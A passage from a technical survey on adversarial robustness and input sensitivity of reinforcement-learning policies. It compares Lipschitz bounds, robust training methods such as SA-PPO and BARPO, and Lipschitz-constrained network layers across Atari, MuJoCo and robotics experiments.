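Masking also occurs in networks that were not designed to hide their gradients. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (Lee and Chandrakasan, 2020) traced one form of it to large score margins. If the score gap of the DQN with a margin of 1 and a constant of 20 has a slope of 20 at the true observation, the gradient of an attacker's softmax loss is 5.4. Multiplying the scores by ten reduces this gradient to 0.009, although the Jacobian grows tenfold and the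 policy stays the same. An attack such as FGSM still works at this point because it uses only the gradient's sign, but with even larger scores the computer rounds the gradient to zero.

Lee and Chandrakasan fixed this by aiming the attack at the second most likely class and smoothing the corners of the ReLUs when computing gradients. One ordinary CIFAR-10 network classified 29% of images correctly under FGSM with a budget of 4/255, but only 7% under the corrected attack. A different network, trained with excessive weight decay (a penalty on large weights), had 7% accuracy against five PGD steps, compared with 0.1% for a network without the penalty. With 100 steps, the penalized network's accuracy fell below 0.1%. A flipped share from a short attack can therefore make one agent look less sensitive than another only because the attack needs more steps to succeed against it.

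### A bound that pruning cannot raise

Upper bounds avoid masking, but a fall in the bound does not imply a fall in sensitivity. Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, studied pruning, which sets some of a network's weights to zero. For activations with slopes of at most 1, they bound the Lipschitz constant by

$$\tilde L=\prod_k\min\Big\{\|W_k\|_F,\ \sqrt{\|W_k\|_1\|W_k\|_\infty}\Big\}.$$

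Here $\|W\|_1$ and $\|W\|_\infty$ are the largest column sum and row sum of absolute weights. Neither norm depends on the signs of the weights, so removing a weight can never raise $\tilde L$. Removing a weight can, however, raise the spectral norm. For the matrix with rows $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, replacing the −1 with 0 raises it from 1.41 to 1.62.

Pedley and colleagues inserted $\tilde L$ into the SA-MDP bound on lost return, which becomes $\alpha c\tilde L\epsilon$, where $c$ converts a change in the network's output into total variation distance. Since $\tilde L$ cannot rise, neither can this bound, and they conclude in their abstract that "pruning never makes the policy less robust". But the theorem proves only that the bound cannot rise, so the actual loss can still grow while staying below it.

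This can happen in a small network with one input and two hidden ReLUs, each of which passes on positive inputs unchanged. The output is three times the first unit minus three times the second, so it is always 0. Pruning the second output weight leaves an output of $3x$ for positive $x$. The bound $\tilde L$ falls from 6 to 4.2, but the true slope rises from 0 to 3 because the pruned weight no longer cancels the other.

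Pedley and colleagues acknowledge the gap in an appendix, which gives a sharper local bound on the total variation distance:

$$c\big(\|J(s)\|_2\,\epsilon+\tfrac12\beta\epsilon^2\big),$$

where $\beta$ limits how fast the Jacobian changes. They note that this bound need not fall under pruning. Their value of $c=1/4$ for softmax policies is also slightly too small. If two equal scores move by 0.1 in opposite directions, the total variation distance is 0.050, but the formula allows only 0.035. Using $\sqrt2/4$ instead corrects this and leaves the pruning argument intact.

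The bound $\tilde L$ is too loose to certify anything for networks of the size used in the experiments. A random 256-by-256 orthogonal matrix, similar to the initial weights of the hidden layers, has a spectral norm of 1 but contributes a factor of about 14 to $\tilde L$. With $\gamma=0.99$, rewards between −1 and 1, the experiments' action noise of 0.1 and a budget of 0.05, the bound on lost return is about $3{,}950\,\tilde L$. This is informative only if $\tilde L$ is below about 0.05.

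Pedley and colleagues compared four pruning methods on three simulated robots, each at the level of pruning that gave the best balance of natural and attacked return. In 11 of the 12 cases, the pruned agent earned more under attack on average than the unpruned one. In the remaining case, on Walker2d, it earned 10% less. The theorem does not guarantee any of these gains, because it covers removing weights from a network whose other weights stay fixed, and these agents kept learning between pruning steps. The researchers note that learning can enlarge the remaining weights and raise $\tilde L$ again.

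### The measures compared

The table covers measures of a single step. It leaves out pixel-occlusion maps, which show where in an image a policy is sensitive, and Lyapunov exponents, which describe how small differences grow over an episode.

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Input-gradient norm | Slope of one output at one observation | Curvature, nearby steps, other outputs |
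| Frobenius norm of the Jacobian | Typical response to small random noise | The worst direction, anything beyond the linear range |
| Spectral norm of the Jacobian | Worst response to a very small $\ell_2$ perturbation | Curvature, nearby steps, the action margin |
| Local Lipschitz constant, gradient ascent | A steep slope that certainly exists | Steeper slopes that the search did not find |
| Product of layer spectral norms | A limit that holds for every input | Cancellation between layers, differences between states |
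| Convex-relaxation bound | A limit on the output change within the budget | How much of the bound is real and how much is looseness |
| Worst-case KL divergence or action difference, by search | A large change within the actual budget | Larger changes not found, whether the change affects the return |
| Margin over Lipschitz constant | Distance within which the action cannot change, if the constant is an upper bound | Safe perturbations beyond that distance, the cost of a wrong action |
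| CLEVER | An estimate of that distance for large networks | Masked gradients, any guarantee |
| Share of actions flipped | Actions that an attack certainly can change | Flips that a stronger attack would find, whether a flip matters |
| Share of actions certified | Actions that no attack within the budget can change | Stable actions that the proof method cannot verify |

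## Experiments that train for robustness

Robust training usually raises a policy's return under attack, but a higher return doesn't by itself show that the policy's input sensitivity fell. Fewer experiments also check whether sensitivity fell, and those that do often measure the same quantity that the training penalised.

### Jacobians of image classifiers

Some of the most direct measurements come from older work on image classifiers. In *Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss*, Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi (2018) trained networks on CIFAR-10 and recorded the largest Jacobian norm at any test image, defined as the largest change in any single output per unit of $\ell_2$ perturbation. They also measured the median length of the perturbation needed to cause an error.

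| Training | Largest Jacobian norm | Median distance to an error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 13.70 | 0.09 |
| Adversarial, FGSM | 6.27 | 0.18 |
| Adversarial, $\ell_2$ gradient step | 5.22 | 0.30 |
| The same, with a gradient penalty and a tanh layer | 1.32 | 0.56 |

Adversarial training alone cut the norm by a factor of 2.6, and the full set of defences cut it tenfold. One of those defences was a penalty on the largest loss gradient in each batch. The tenfold drop can't all be attributed to the penalty, because the same network also had a tanh layer that limits the scores before the softmax. Adding the penalty to adversarial training raised the median distance only from 0.30 to 0.31, while the network with the tanh layer but no penalty reached 0.61.

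In a smaller network, the two measurements led to opposite conclusions about robustness. Adversarial training lowered the largest Jacobian norm from 2.12 to 0.85. Adding the tanh layer raised the norm to 1.30, but it also increased the median distance from 0.29 to 0.38. One likely reason is that the largest norm comes from a single image, while the median distance describes a typical one. The distance also depends on the margin between the scores.

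Adversarial training lowered the sensitivity of these classifiers, as Simon-Gabriel et al. and Roth et al. also found in 2019. A policy is a harder case because its actions determine which inputs it receives.

### Smoothness regularisation on simulated robots

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues tested their penalties on policies. For PPO, they used settings that other researchers had tuned and changed only the penalty weight. They ran five attacks on each agent, for 50 episodes each, and took the lowest average return as the attacked return. Hopper is a one-legged robot, and Humanoid is a two-legged one with 376 inputs. Each cell below gives the natural return and then the attacked return.

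| Task and budget | Standard PPO | Adversarial training, half the steps | SA-PPO, Langevin search | SA-PPO, convex relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.075 | 3,168 / 733 | 174 / 42 | 3,523 / 1,403 | 3,704 / 1,224 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | 4,620 / 914 | −11 / −12 | 4,912 / 2,468 | 4,487 / 2,076 |
| Humanoid, 0.075 | 5,271 / 884 | 234 / 98 | 6,624 / 6,074 | 6,401 / 4,690 |

SA-PPO with Langevin search nearly doubled the return under attack on Hopper and raised it almost sevenfold on Humanoid. The return without an attack fell little, if at all, and on Humanoid it rose by a quarter. Results vary a lot between PPO runs, so Zhang and colleagues trained at least 15 agents per task with each method. The median and both quartiles of the return under attack also improved.

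They also computed certified upper bounds on sensitivity. For the SA-PPO agents trained with convex relaxation, the KL divergence between the action distributions on true and altered observations was at most 0.12 on Hopper, 0.10 on Walker2d and 3.5 on Humanoid. For the standard agents, the bounds were 32, 32 and 925,140. The true fall in sensitivity is probably much smaller than these ratios, because bounds on ordinary networks are very loose. But the low bounds prove that the robust agents respond little to altered observations. On Hopper, a divergence of 0.12 corresponds to a shift in the mean action of about half a standard deviation.

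Even so, that Hopper agent lost two thirds of its return under attack, while the Humanoid agent, which had by far the weakest guarantee of the three, lost only about a quarter.

The DDPG experiments show the same mismatch more clearly. In these experiments, the bounds apply to the action itself, whose components each lie between −1 and 1. The returns are from the agent whose return under attack was the median of 11 training runs.

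| Task and budget | Bound on action change, standard | Bound on action change, SA-DDPG | Returns, standard | Returns, SA-DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, 0.2 | 3.97 | 0.18 | 1,487 / 142 | 2,254 / 1,820 |
| Hopper, 0.075 | 2.61 | 0.05 | 3,302 / 606 | 3,128 / 1,202 |
| Inverted pendulum, 0.3 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 1,000 / 92 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| Reacher, 1.5 | 1.49 | 0.20 | −4.4 / −27.9 | −5.2 / −12.4 |
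| Walker2d, 0.05 | 2.48 | 0.17 | 1,870 / 790 | 4,540 / 1,986 |

On Hopper, an adversary can change the SA-DDPG agent's action by at most 0.05 on average, yet the agent loses 62% of its return. On the inverted pendulum, the bound is 0.79, only a fifth below the standard agent's, and the agent loses no return. The pendulum's bound may be loose, but a loose bound can't explain Hopper's loss, because the true change would then be even smaller than 0.05. The bounds are averages, so a few states may allow much larger changes, and an attacked robot may end up in states where the policy responds more strongly. Hopper may also balance so precariously that small errors topple it.

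Within each task, the agent with the lower bound kept more of its return, but comparing bounds across tasks did little to predict how much return an agent would lose.

### Certified actions in Atari games

For DQNs, Zhang and colleagues measured the share of actions that convex relaxation could certify. The perturbation budget was 1/255, and the scores under attack come from ten-step PGD.

| Game | Adversarial training | SA-DQN, PGD | SA-DQN, convex relaxation | Actions certified, convex relaxation |
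|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 10.1 / −21 | 21 / 21 | 21 / 21 | 100% |
| Freeway | 25.4 / 0 | 33.9 / 23.7 | 30 / 30 | 100% |
| BankHeist | 1,126 / 9 | 1,245 / 1,006 | 1,235 / 1,232 | 98.4% |
| RoadRunner | 22,944 / 14 | 34,032 / 20,402 | 44,638 / 44,732 | 47.5% |

The relaxation certified no actions of the agents in the other two columns, so for the PGD-trained agents the experiment shows a higher score under attack but doesn't prove that their actions stay the same. It does prove this for the agents trained with relaxation on Pong and Freeway. It doesn't prove that these agents' action scores respond less to the input, since a wider margin between those scores would also keep the actions fixed.

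Training for such a proof can lower the score without an attack and take longer, as it did on Freeway. A standard DQN scored 34 without an attack and 0 with one. The PGD-trained agent scored almost 34 without an attack, but ten points less with one. The agent trained with relaxation scored four points less than the standard DQN without an attack, but its score didn't drop under attack. Its training took about 50 hours on one graphics card, compared with 15 for a standard DQN.

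### Why training on attacked observations failed

Adversarial training failed in these experiments, in different ways for PPO and DDPG. The PPO agents never learned the task. The Hopper agent trained with every step under attack had a return of about 6, even with no attacker present. The DDPG agents learned the task but gained no robustness. The Hopper agent trained with half its steps under attack had a return of 2,694 without an attacker but only 41 under attack, compared with 606 for the standard agent under the same attack. Even under the type of attack it had trained against, which uses the agent's own critic, it had a return of 1,789, compared with 2,504 for the standard agent.

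Zhang and colleagues did not isolate the cause, but a weakness in the PPO attack may be part of it. PPO learns the value $V(s)$ of each state but not the value of each action, so the training attack looked for the altered observation $\hat s$ with the lowest $V(\hat s)$. Zhang and colleagues point out that this is the wrong target, because $V(\hat s)$ is the value of being in state $\hat s$, not of taking the action $\pi(\hat s)$ in the true state. In Pong, for example, the attack might show the ball just out of reach below the paddle when it is actually below the paddle but within reach. The agent moves down in both cases, so it learns nothing about the observations that would mislead it.

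*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* argues that a fixed limit on attack strength suits reinforcement learning poorly because the effects of perturbations build up over an episode. In the paper's example, an agent can recover from almost any false observation in open ground, but one false observation on a narrow bridge can end the episode. If the only route to the reward crosses the bridge, an agent under constant attack never reaches the reward and has nothing to learn from. Attacks weak enough for the agent to cross the bridge would teach it little elsewhere.

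The proposed remedy adjusts the attacker's budget in each state so that the agent can still achieve at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the return that the attacker could otherwise destroy. If the best possible return from a state is 100 without an attack and 20 under the worst attack, then $\alpha=0.5$ limits the attacker to perturbations that leave a return of at least 60 achievable. Agents trained with intermediate values of $\alpha$ withstood a wide range of perturbation sizes, kept their natural performance, and did better than agents trained with fixed or randomly chosen budgets. According to the paper, this training should also make agents less sensitive to isolated perturbations, but its main evidence is the return they achieved.

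A third possible cause comes from Ahmed (2026), *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*. When Ahmed computed the training attacks against the current policy, the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness, fell below 0.2 within a few iterations. The maximum with five actions is 1.61, so the policy had almost stopped exploring. Ahmed avoided this by computing the attacks against a frozen copy of an ordinary agent.

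SA-PPO largely avoids these problems. Its agent acts on true observations during training, so it can still find the reward, and the attack affects training only through the penalty.

### Standard against worst-case optimisation

Later experiments show that adversarial training does not always collapse completely. In December 2025, *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* compared standard PPO with ARPO, a version that maximises the return under the strongest adversary it can find. The researchers trained 17 agents per method and reported the median. They used six attacks, including two in which the attacker is a trained agent. The last column shows BARPO, their proposed improvement.

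| Task and budget | Standard PPO | ARPO | SA-PPO | BARPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.075 | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,518 / 1,286 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,875 / 997 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant, 0.15 | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,367 / 2,355 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

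On Ant, the ARPO agent lost only 4% of its return under the worst attack, but its natural return was less than a third of the standard agent's. An agent with a low return has little return to lose, so the small drop is weak evidence of insensitivity.

The same researchers had argued earlier that the best natural policy and the best robust policy coincide in most tasks, so they attribute the low returns to the optimisation. Gradient ascent moves from one policy to a slightly better neighbour. Suppose three neighbouring policies have natural returns of 20, 50 and 100, and the strongest adversary lowers these returns by 0, 45 and 10. Standard training moves from the first policy to the second and then to the third. Under attack, the returns are 20, 5 and 90, so an agent that starts at the first policy stays there, because it could reach the third only by passing through the second, which is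 worse. The paper calls such points "sticky" stationary points.

The researchers show this in a decision problem with two states and two actions, where about a third of the starting policies ended at a stationary point with a low return. They also prove that in some problems a single policy connects two parts of the set of robust policies, so removing it splits the set in two. The evidence for the robots is indirect. It rests on the prediction that if strong adversaries create these low-return stationary points, a different adversary should lead to better policies.

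BARPO tests this with an adversary that searches for the observation that changes the action distribution most, as measured by KL divergence, instead of the one that lowers the return most. The agent still maximises its return under that attack. This change alone raised the natural return by 75% to 156% over ARPO. It raised the worst attacked return by 4% on Hopper and by 61% to 209% on the other three robots.

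The version of BARPO in the table also mixes in the standard objective. When the researchers did the same with ARPO, its natural return slightly exceeded BARPO's on three of the four robots, so the adversary isn't the only thing that can free an agent from a poor policy. But this did not make ARPO as robust as BARPO. On Ant, its worst return under attack was 1,185, compared with 2,825 for BARPO. These results fit the idea of sticky points, but they also fit the simpler explanation that a very strong attack leaves the agent too little reward to learn from.

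None of these figures measures sensitivity. BARPO's adversary seeks large changes in the policy's output, but the agent's objective rewards it for keeping its return, not for changing its output less. Under the attack that seeks the largest action change, the BARPO agent's return on Ant fell from 5,024 to 4,843, while the standard agent's fell from 5,381 to 1,768. The BARPO agent's actions may have changed less than the standard agent's, or in ways that did less harm.

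### Penalties weighted by how much a state matters

A plain smoothness penalty gives harmless and disastrous changes of action the same weight. One remedy is to multiply each state's penalty by the gap between the scores of its best and worst actions. In the invented Pong scores from earlier, that gap is 0.02 when the ball is far away and 1.50 when it is about to pass the paddle, so the penalty has 75 times as much weight in the frame where a wrong action can lose the point.

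WocaR-RL (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) builds on this idea. It also estimates the worst return an attacker could cause, without running an attacker during training. In the 2025 comparison, its worst attacked return was higher than SA-PPO's on HalfCheetah (2,270 against 1,443) and slightly higher on Walker2d. It was lower on Hopper and on Ant (1,830 against 2,355 on Ant). WocaR-RL differs from SA-PPO in more than the weights, so these results don't isolate the weights' effect.

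Weighting should also affect measured sensitivity. Training this way does little to reduce the policy's sensitivity in states where the choice of action hardly matters. Its average sensitivity could therefore stay high even if it responds very little to input changes in the states where an attack would do harm. Averaging sensitivity with the same weights would be a fairer test.

### A larger safe radius with less success

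In path-finding experiments, Ahmed reports both a sensitivity figure and success under attack. Four agents must reach their goals on an eight-by-eight grid within 64 steps. All four use the same network, and each sees only a five-by-five window, encoded as 75 numbers. If a perturbation makes one agent turn the wrong way, that agent can block the others.

Ahmed's basic recipe trains a policy with PPO, partly on attacked observations, and adds two penalties, the SA-PPO penalty and a smaller one on the response to random noise. It then keeps the network version that does best under attack rather than the one with the highest natural return. A second recipe continues the training with MACER, a term that rewards a larger certified radius.

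The radius comes from adding Gaussian noise to an observation many times and recording which action the policy picks most often. If it picks that action with probability $p$, and the noise has standard deviation 0.10, then no perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length below

$$R = 0.10\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the most common action. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For $p=0.92$, the radius is 0.14.

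| Training | Success without attack | Success in the worst of 21 attack settings | Mean certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 95.8% | 2.5% | 0.088 |
| Basic recipe | 96.7% | 59.2% | 0.139 |
| Basic recipe, then MACER | 95.0% | 77.5% | 0.141 |
| Copy of a robust agent, trained with MACER | 57.5% | 0.8% | 0.207 |

The basic recipe had both a larger radius, which indicates lower sensitivity, and higher success under attack than standard PPO. MACER, however, added another 18 percentage points of success but only 0.002 to the radius, much less than the variation between training runs. The copied agent had the largest radius but the lowest success under attack. Its radius was close to the maximum of about 0.22 that the test could report with 500 noise samples per state.

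Ahmed's explanation is that the copied agent learned from states its teacher had visited and then entered others. Its actions were consistent but often wrong. The radius is also small compared with the attacks. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.20 on 75 inputs allows a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length of up to 1.73, about twelve times the best agent's radius. And the guarantee applies to a version of the policy that averages over noise, not to the one Ahmed ran on the grid.

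Ahmed also drew one time step under six kinds of attack and marked every action that changed. Fewer actions changed under the MACER-trained policy than under the standard one. A single time step is only an illustration, and the share of actions flipped over whole episodes would be stronger evidence.

### Robustness from the decision rule

A policy can also become more robust without any change to its network. In *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (November 2026) studied a defence that keeps a list of the true states consistent with everything the agent has observed and done. For each action, the agent finds its lowest score across those states, then takes the action whose lowest score is highest. The original method (Sun and Zheng, 2024) uses this pessimistic rule both to learn the scores and to choose actions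 afterwards. The 2026 paper tests which of the two uses provides the robustness.

In one test, an agent crosses a small continuous map to reach a reward while avoiding two bombs. The attacker tries 32 altered positions at each step and picks the one that leads to the worst action. These are the average returns over five training runs:

| How the agent learned its scores | Takes the highest-scoring action | Uses the pessimistic rule |
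|---|---|---|
| Pessimistically, under attack | −15.4 | 0.8 |
| Under attack, with the ordinary learning rule | −17.0 | 1.9 |

Nearly all the protection came from the rule for choosing actions. Over ten runs, agents that had trained under attack with the ordinary learning rule and then took the highest-scoring action earned −16.1, compared with −20.8 for standard agents. Training under attack probably added little protection because the learning rule used the true states to update the scores. The attack changed which states the agent visited, but the network was never trained to score actions well from altered observations. Training under attack therefore does not necessarily lower a network's sensitivity.

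On the same map, a ten-step PGD attack changed the standard agent's highest-scoring action in 28% of the visited states. The policy was plainly sensitive, but the attack barely lowered its average return, from 4.08 to 4.06.

On a five-by-five grid where the attacker could report any neighbouring cell, the pessimistic rule made the agent so cautious that most episodes ran to the limit of 1,000 steps even without an attack. Its average return there was −687, compared with 7 for a standard agent. Using the rule also requires knowing the attacker's budget, and in the continuous tasks it used an exact model of the environment.

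On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, Venkatesh and colleagues applied the pessimistic rule to standard networks without further training. Random noise cut the average return from 500 to 291 with the usual choice of action. With the pessimistic rule, the return stayed at 500, but each decision took roughly 34 times as long. Both used the same weights, so the Jacobian at every observation was also the same.

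## Experiments that fix the sensitivity and measure robustness

Robust training can change an agent's action margins, its natural return and the states it visits, as well as its sensitivity, so any of these changes could explain a gain in robustness. A more direct test is to limit the Lipschitz constant, train the agent for return alone and then attack it. If robustness rises each time the limit is lowered, lower sensitivity is probably part of the cause.

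Barbara and colleagues ran this test on a pendulum and on Pong. They trained their agents without attacks, and only the network's structure limited the agents' sensitivity.

### Four layers with a built-in limit

They compared four types of layer, each with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Scaling a stack of these layers by $\overline L$ gives a network whose Lipschitz constant is at most $\overline L$.

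Spectral normalisation divides all of a weight matrix's singular values by the largest one. Singular values of 10 and 1, for example, become 1 and 0.1. If five such layers are stacked with their singular directions aligned, a signal along the weaker direction comes out 100,000 times smaller than it went in.

The almost orthogonal Lipschitz (AOL) layer rescales each column of the matrix $A$ separately:

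$$W=AD,\qquad D_{ii}=\Big(\textstyle\sum_j|A^\top A|_{ij}\Big)^{-1/2}.$$

If the columns of $A$ are at right angles to one another, every singular value of $W$ is 1. Otherwise at least one is smaller.

The Cayley layer avoids this shrinkage. It takes any square matrix $P$, forms $S=P-P^\top$ and uses the weights $W=(I-S)(I+S)^{-1}$. $W$ is always orthogonal, so it preserves the length of every signal. With two inputs and two outputs, $W$ is a rotation.

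The Sandwich layer, which Ruigang Wang and Ian Manchester introduced in 2023, limits the weights and the activation together:

$$g(x)=\sqrt2\,A^\top\Psi\,\sigma\big(\sqrt2\,\Psi^{-1}Bx+b\big),\qquad AA^\top+BB^\top=I.$$

$\Psi$ is a diagonal matrix with positive entries, and $\sigma$ is an activation with slopes between 0 and 1. If $D$ is the diagonal matrix of those slopes, the layer's Jacobian is $2A^\top\Psi D\Psi^{-1}B$. Diagonal matrices commute, so $\Psi$ cancels and leaves $2A^\top DB$. The condition on $A$ and $B$ keeps the norm of this product at or below 1. The individual weight matrices may therefore have norms above 1, which is not possible in the other three layers. Every linear layer with a norm of at most 1 is a special case of the Sandwich layer.

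### Swinging up a pendulum

In the first task, the agent swings a pendulum upright and keeps it there with at most 1 newton metre of torque in either direction. Without disturbances, the best policy switches abruptly between the two directions. An unconstrained network learned these sharp switches and earned a return of −153, while a Sandwich network with a bound of 4 learned a smoother policy and earned −157.

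The simulator was differentiable, so the attack could follow the gradient of the return itself instead of looking for large changes in torque. With an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.11, the attack stopped the unconstrained policy from keeping the pendulum upright, while the bounded policy kept it up with small oscillations. With a bound of 4, a perturbation of that size can change the torque by at most 0.44, but near a switch it can completely reverse the unconstrained policy's torque, a change of 2.

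A delay of 0.1 seconds (two time steps) had the same effect on the two policies. A late reading is wrong by however far the pendulum has since moved, so a policy with sharp switches reverses its torque too late.

Barbara and colleagues trained ten networks at each setting and tested them from 1,024 random starting states. Robustness to both the delay and the attack declined smoothly as the bound rose. A bound of 3 was too tight and made control worse, and the agents trained with it were the only ones that did not reach roughly the same reward in training. The researchers suggest this is because good swing-up policies need rapid changes in torque, which such a low bound may rule out.

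### Pong under a falling bound

The Pong experiment used four networks per setting and 20 games per test. The game isn't differentiable, so the attack used PGD to maximize the change in the policy's output. The last three columns give the smallest perturbation that brought the average score below zero.

| Network | Highest sensitivity found | Score without attack | Random noise | $\ell_2$ attack | $\ell_\infty$ attack |
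|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 738 | 20.1 | 18.7 | 19.5 | 0.38 |
| Sandwich, bound 100 | 42.5 | 20.2 | 20.1 | 43.3 | 0.63 |
| Sandwich, bound 60 | 28.0 | 20.6 | 23.9 | 58.1 | 0.94 |
| Sandwich, bound 20 | 12.4 | 20.2 | 30.8 | 99.2 | 1.53 |
| Sandwich, bound 10 | 6.9 | 19.5 | 35.0 | over 200 | 2.08 |
| Sandwich, bound 5 | 4.2 | 17.5 | 33.4 | 183 | 2.01 |

The attack sizes make sense only if pixel values run from 0 to 255. On that scale, an $\ell_\infty$ attack needed less than half a grey level to succeed against the unconstrained network and about two grey levels against the network with a bound of 10.

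Each reduction in the bound from 100 to 10 made the agent harder to beat in all three tests, while its score without an attack barely changed. The Sandwich networks differ only in their input and output scale factors, so this is good evidence that limiting sensitivity makes a Pong agent more robust. The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of sensitivity, because networks with lower bounds also learned more slowly and may have ended up with policies that differ in other ways. Slow learning may also explain the results at a bound of 5, where training may not have finished.

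Robustness rose by a smaller factor than sensitivity fell. If the action margins stayed the same, halving the sensitivity should double the perturbation needed. As the bound fell from 100 to 20, the highest sensitivity found fell by a factor of 3.4, but the $\ell_2$ attack size rose by a factor of only 2.3. The unconstrained network was 17 times as sensitive as the Sandwich network with a bound of 100, yet beating it took a perturbation almost half as large. The unconstrained network may have had wider action margins, or it may have been most sensitive to inputs that rarely occur in games.

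The protection was also weaker outside the bound's norm. Compared with the unconstrained network, a bound of 10 raised the attack size more than tenfold for $\ell_2$ attacks, about fivefold for $\ell_\infty$ attacks and less than twofold for random noise. An $\ell_2$ bound guarantees little against $\ell_\infty$ attacks when there are many inputs. In Pong, for example, changing each pixel by one grey level could still change the output by up to 168 times the bound. Barbara and colleagues describe the extra $\ell_\infty$ robustness as a bonus.

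Successful $\ell_2$ attacks on the bounded agent made the opponent's paddle appear in the wrong place and obscured the puck. They also altered the white walls at the edges of the screen, perhaps because the network's early layers respond similarly to straight walls and paddles.

### The same bound, different policies

The other layer types gave very different results at the same bounds. A dash means the agents lost even without an attack, so Barbara and colleagues reported no attack size.

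| Bound | Layer | Highest sensitivity found | Score without attack | $\ell_2$ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Spectral normalisation | 6.1 | −18.7 | – |
| 20 | AOL | 7.6 | −9.3 | – |
| 20 | Cayley | 16.6 | 20.0 | 129 |
| 20 | Sandwich | 12.4 | 20.2 | 99.2 |
| 100 | Spectral normalisation | 42.4 | 14.8 | 21.3 |
| 100 | AOL | 17.4 | 8.9 | 42.3 |
| 100 | Cayley | 47.0 | 20.4 | 54.0 |
| 100 | Sandwich | 42.5 | 20.2 | 43.3 |

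Spectral normalisation and AOL never produced a winning agent at bounds of 5, 10 or 20. Barbara and colleagues suggest that these layers restrict training to a small set of very smooth networks, none of which plays well. However, the Sandwich network with a bound of 5 had a lower measured sensitivity than the spectrally normalised one with a bound of 20, and it won by 17.5 points on average while the other lost by 18.7. Smoothness alone therefore cannot explain the losses. Either spectral normalisation cannot represent smooth policies that play well, or training does not find them in the time allowed. All the networks used settings chosen for the unconstrained one, and those with spectral normalisation or AOL learned very slowly.

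At a bound of 100, the agents with spectral normalisation and the Sandwich layer had the same measured sensitivity, but beating the Sandwich agent took a perturbation twice as large. Part of the gap comes from the test, because the spectrally normalised agent normally wins by 14.8 and so has fewer points to lose before its score turns negative. Differences in action margin could explain the rest.

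Networks that came closer to their sensitivity bound were not always more robust. At a bound of 10, the Cayley network came closer to the bound than the Sandwich network but scored lower and was less robust to attacks. At bounds of 20 and above, the Cayley agents withstood larger $\ell_2$ attacks than the Sandwich agents, even though the Cayley agents had higher measured sensitivity.

A study of a different kind of network supports the view that some layers are more flexible than others under the same kind of limit. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) trains networks to certify regions of the state space that a controlled system will not leave. For a pendulum, the certified region covered 74% of the state space with Sandwich layers, 61% with orthogonal layers and 60% with spectral normalisation. For a pole on a cart, it covered about 5% with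 all three, so the advantage of Sandwich layers depends on the task.

### Copying an expert under a limit

A bound can change what a reinforcement learning agent explores, and therefore the data it learns from. Behaviour cloning avoids this problem because every network learns from the same recordings. Wu and colleagues recorded 100 episodes from an expert on each of four tasks and trained networks to copy the expert.

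The experiments limited the product of the layers' $\ell_\infty$ norms (the largest absolute row sum of each weight matrix). Each layer had a trainable cap on its norm, and a penalty applied only when the product of the caps exceeded a chosen target. For comparison, the experiments also included copies trained with the smoothness penalty of Shen and colleagues. The attacked return is the lowest of three average returns, each measured under a different disturbance: random noise, an attack that uses learned action values, and an adversary trained to change the policy's output as much as possible. Each table cell gives the natural return and then the attacked return.

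| Task and budget | Target | Ordinary cloning | Lipschitz limit | Smoothness penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.03 | 50 | 3,340 / 889 | 3,330 / 1,094 | 3,182 / 873 |
| Walker2d, 0.03 | 30 | 4,378 / 1,394 | 4,370 / 2,268 | 4,418 / 1,379 |
| Humanoid, 0.03 | 5 | 5,399 / 2,348 | 5,313 / 3,548 | 5,449 / 2,430 |
| CartPole, 0.10 | 10 | 483 / 186 | 473 / 207 | 440 / 177 |

The limit raised the return under attack on every task and lowered the natural return by at most about 2%. The averages cover 300 episodes but only four training runs, and returns varied widely. On Walker2d, the standard deviation under attack was about 1,600, almost twice the gain from the limit.

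Wu and colleagues also varied the target. Lower targets generally meant a smaller drop under attack, but very low ones reduced the natural return and very high ones had no effect. The pendulum and Pong experiments showed the same pattern, but here there were adversaries and the target did not affect exploration.

Wu and colleagues did not measure the networks' actual sensitivity, so it is less clear how much the limit lowered it. On Hopper, a limit of 50 still allows a perturbation of 0.03 to change each action component by 1.5, three quarters of its range. The gain there must come from the network being smoother than its limit requires, at least in the states that mattered.

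### Robots under noise and disturbances

Barbara and colleagues left open whether their results would carry over to real robots. Several studies have since tested smoother policies on larger machines, but against noise and physical disturbances instead of an adversary.

He and Nakamura (2026), in *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, trained a humanoid robot to give way when something pushes it. Their policy sets a target position for each joint, and a fixed controller pulls the joint towards the target like a spring. If the policy moves the target when the joint moves, the spring behaves as if it had a different stiffness. For one joint, the effective stiffness is

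$$K_{\text{eq}}=K_p(1-\alpha J),$$

where $K_p$ is the controller's own stiffness, $J$ is the derivative of the policy's output with respect to the joint's position, and $\alpha$ is a scale factor of 0.25. If $K_p$ is 100, a policy with $J=0$ leaves the stiffness at 100, one with $J=-2$ raises it to 150, and one with $J=2$ lowers it to 50. So making the robot softer than its controller requires a policy that is *more* sensitive to the joint's position, in the right direction.

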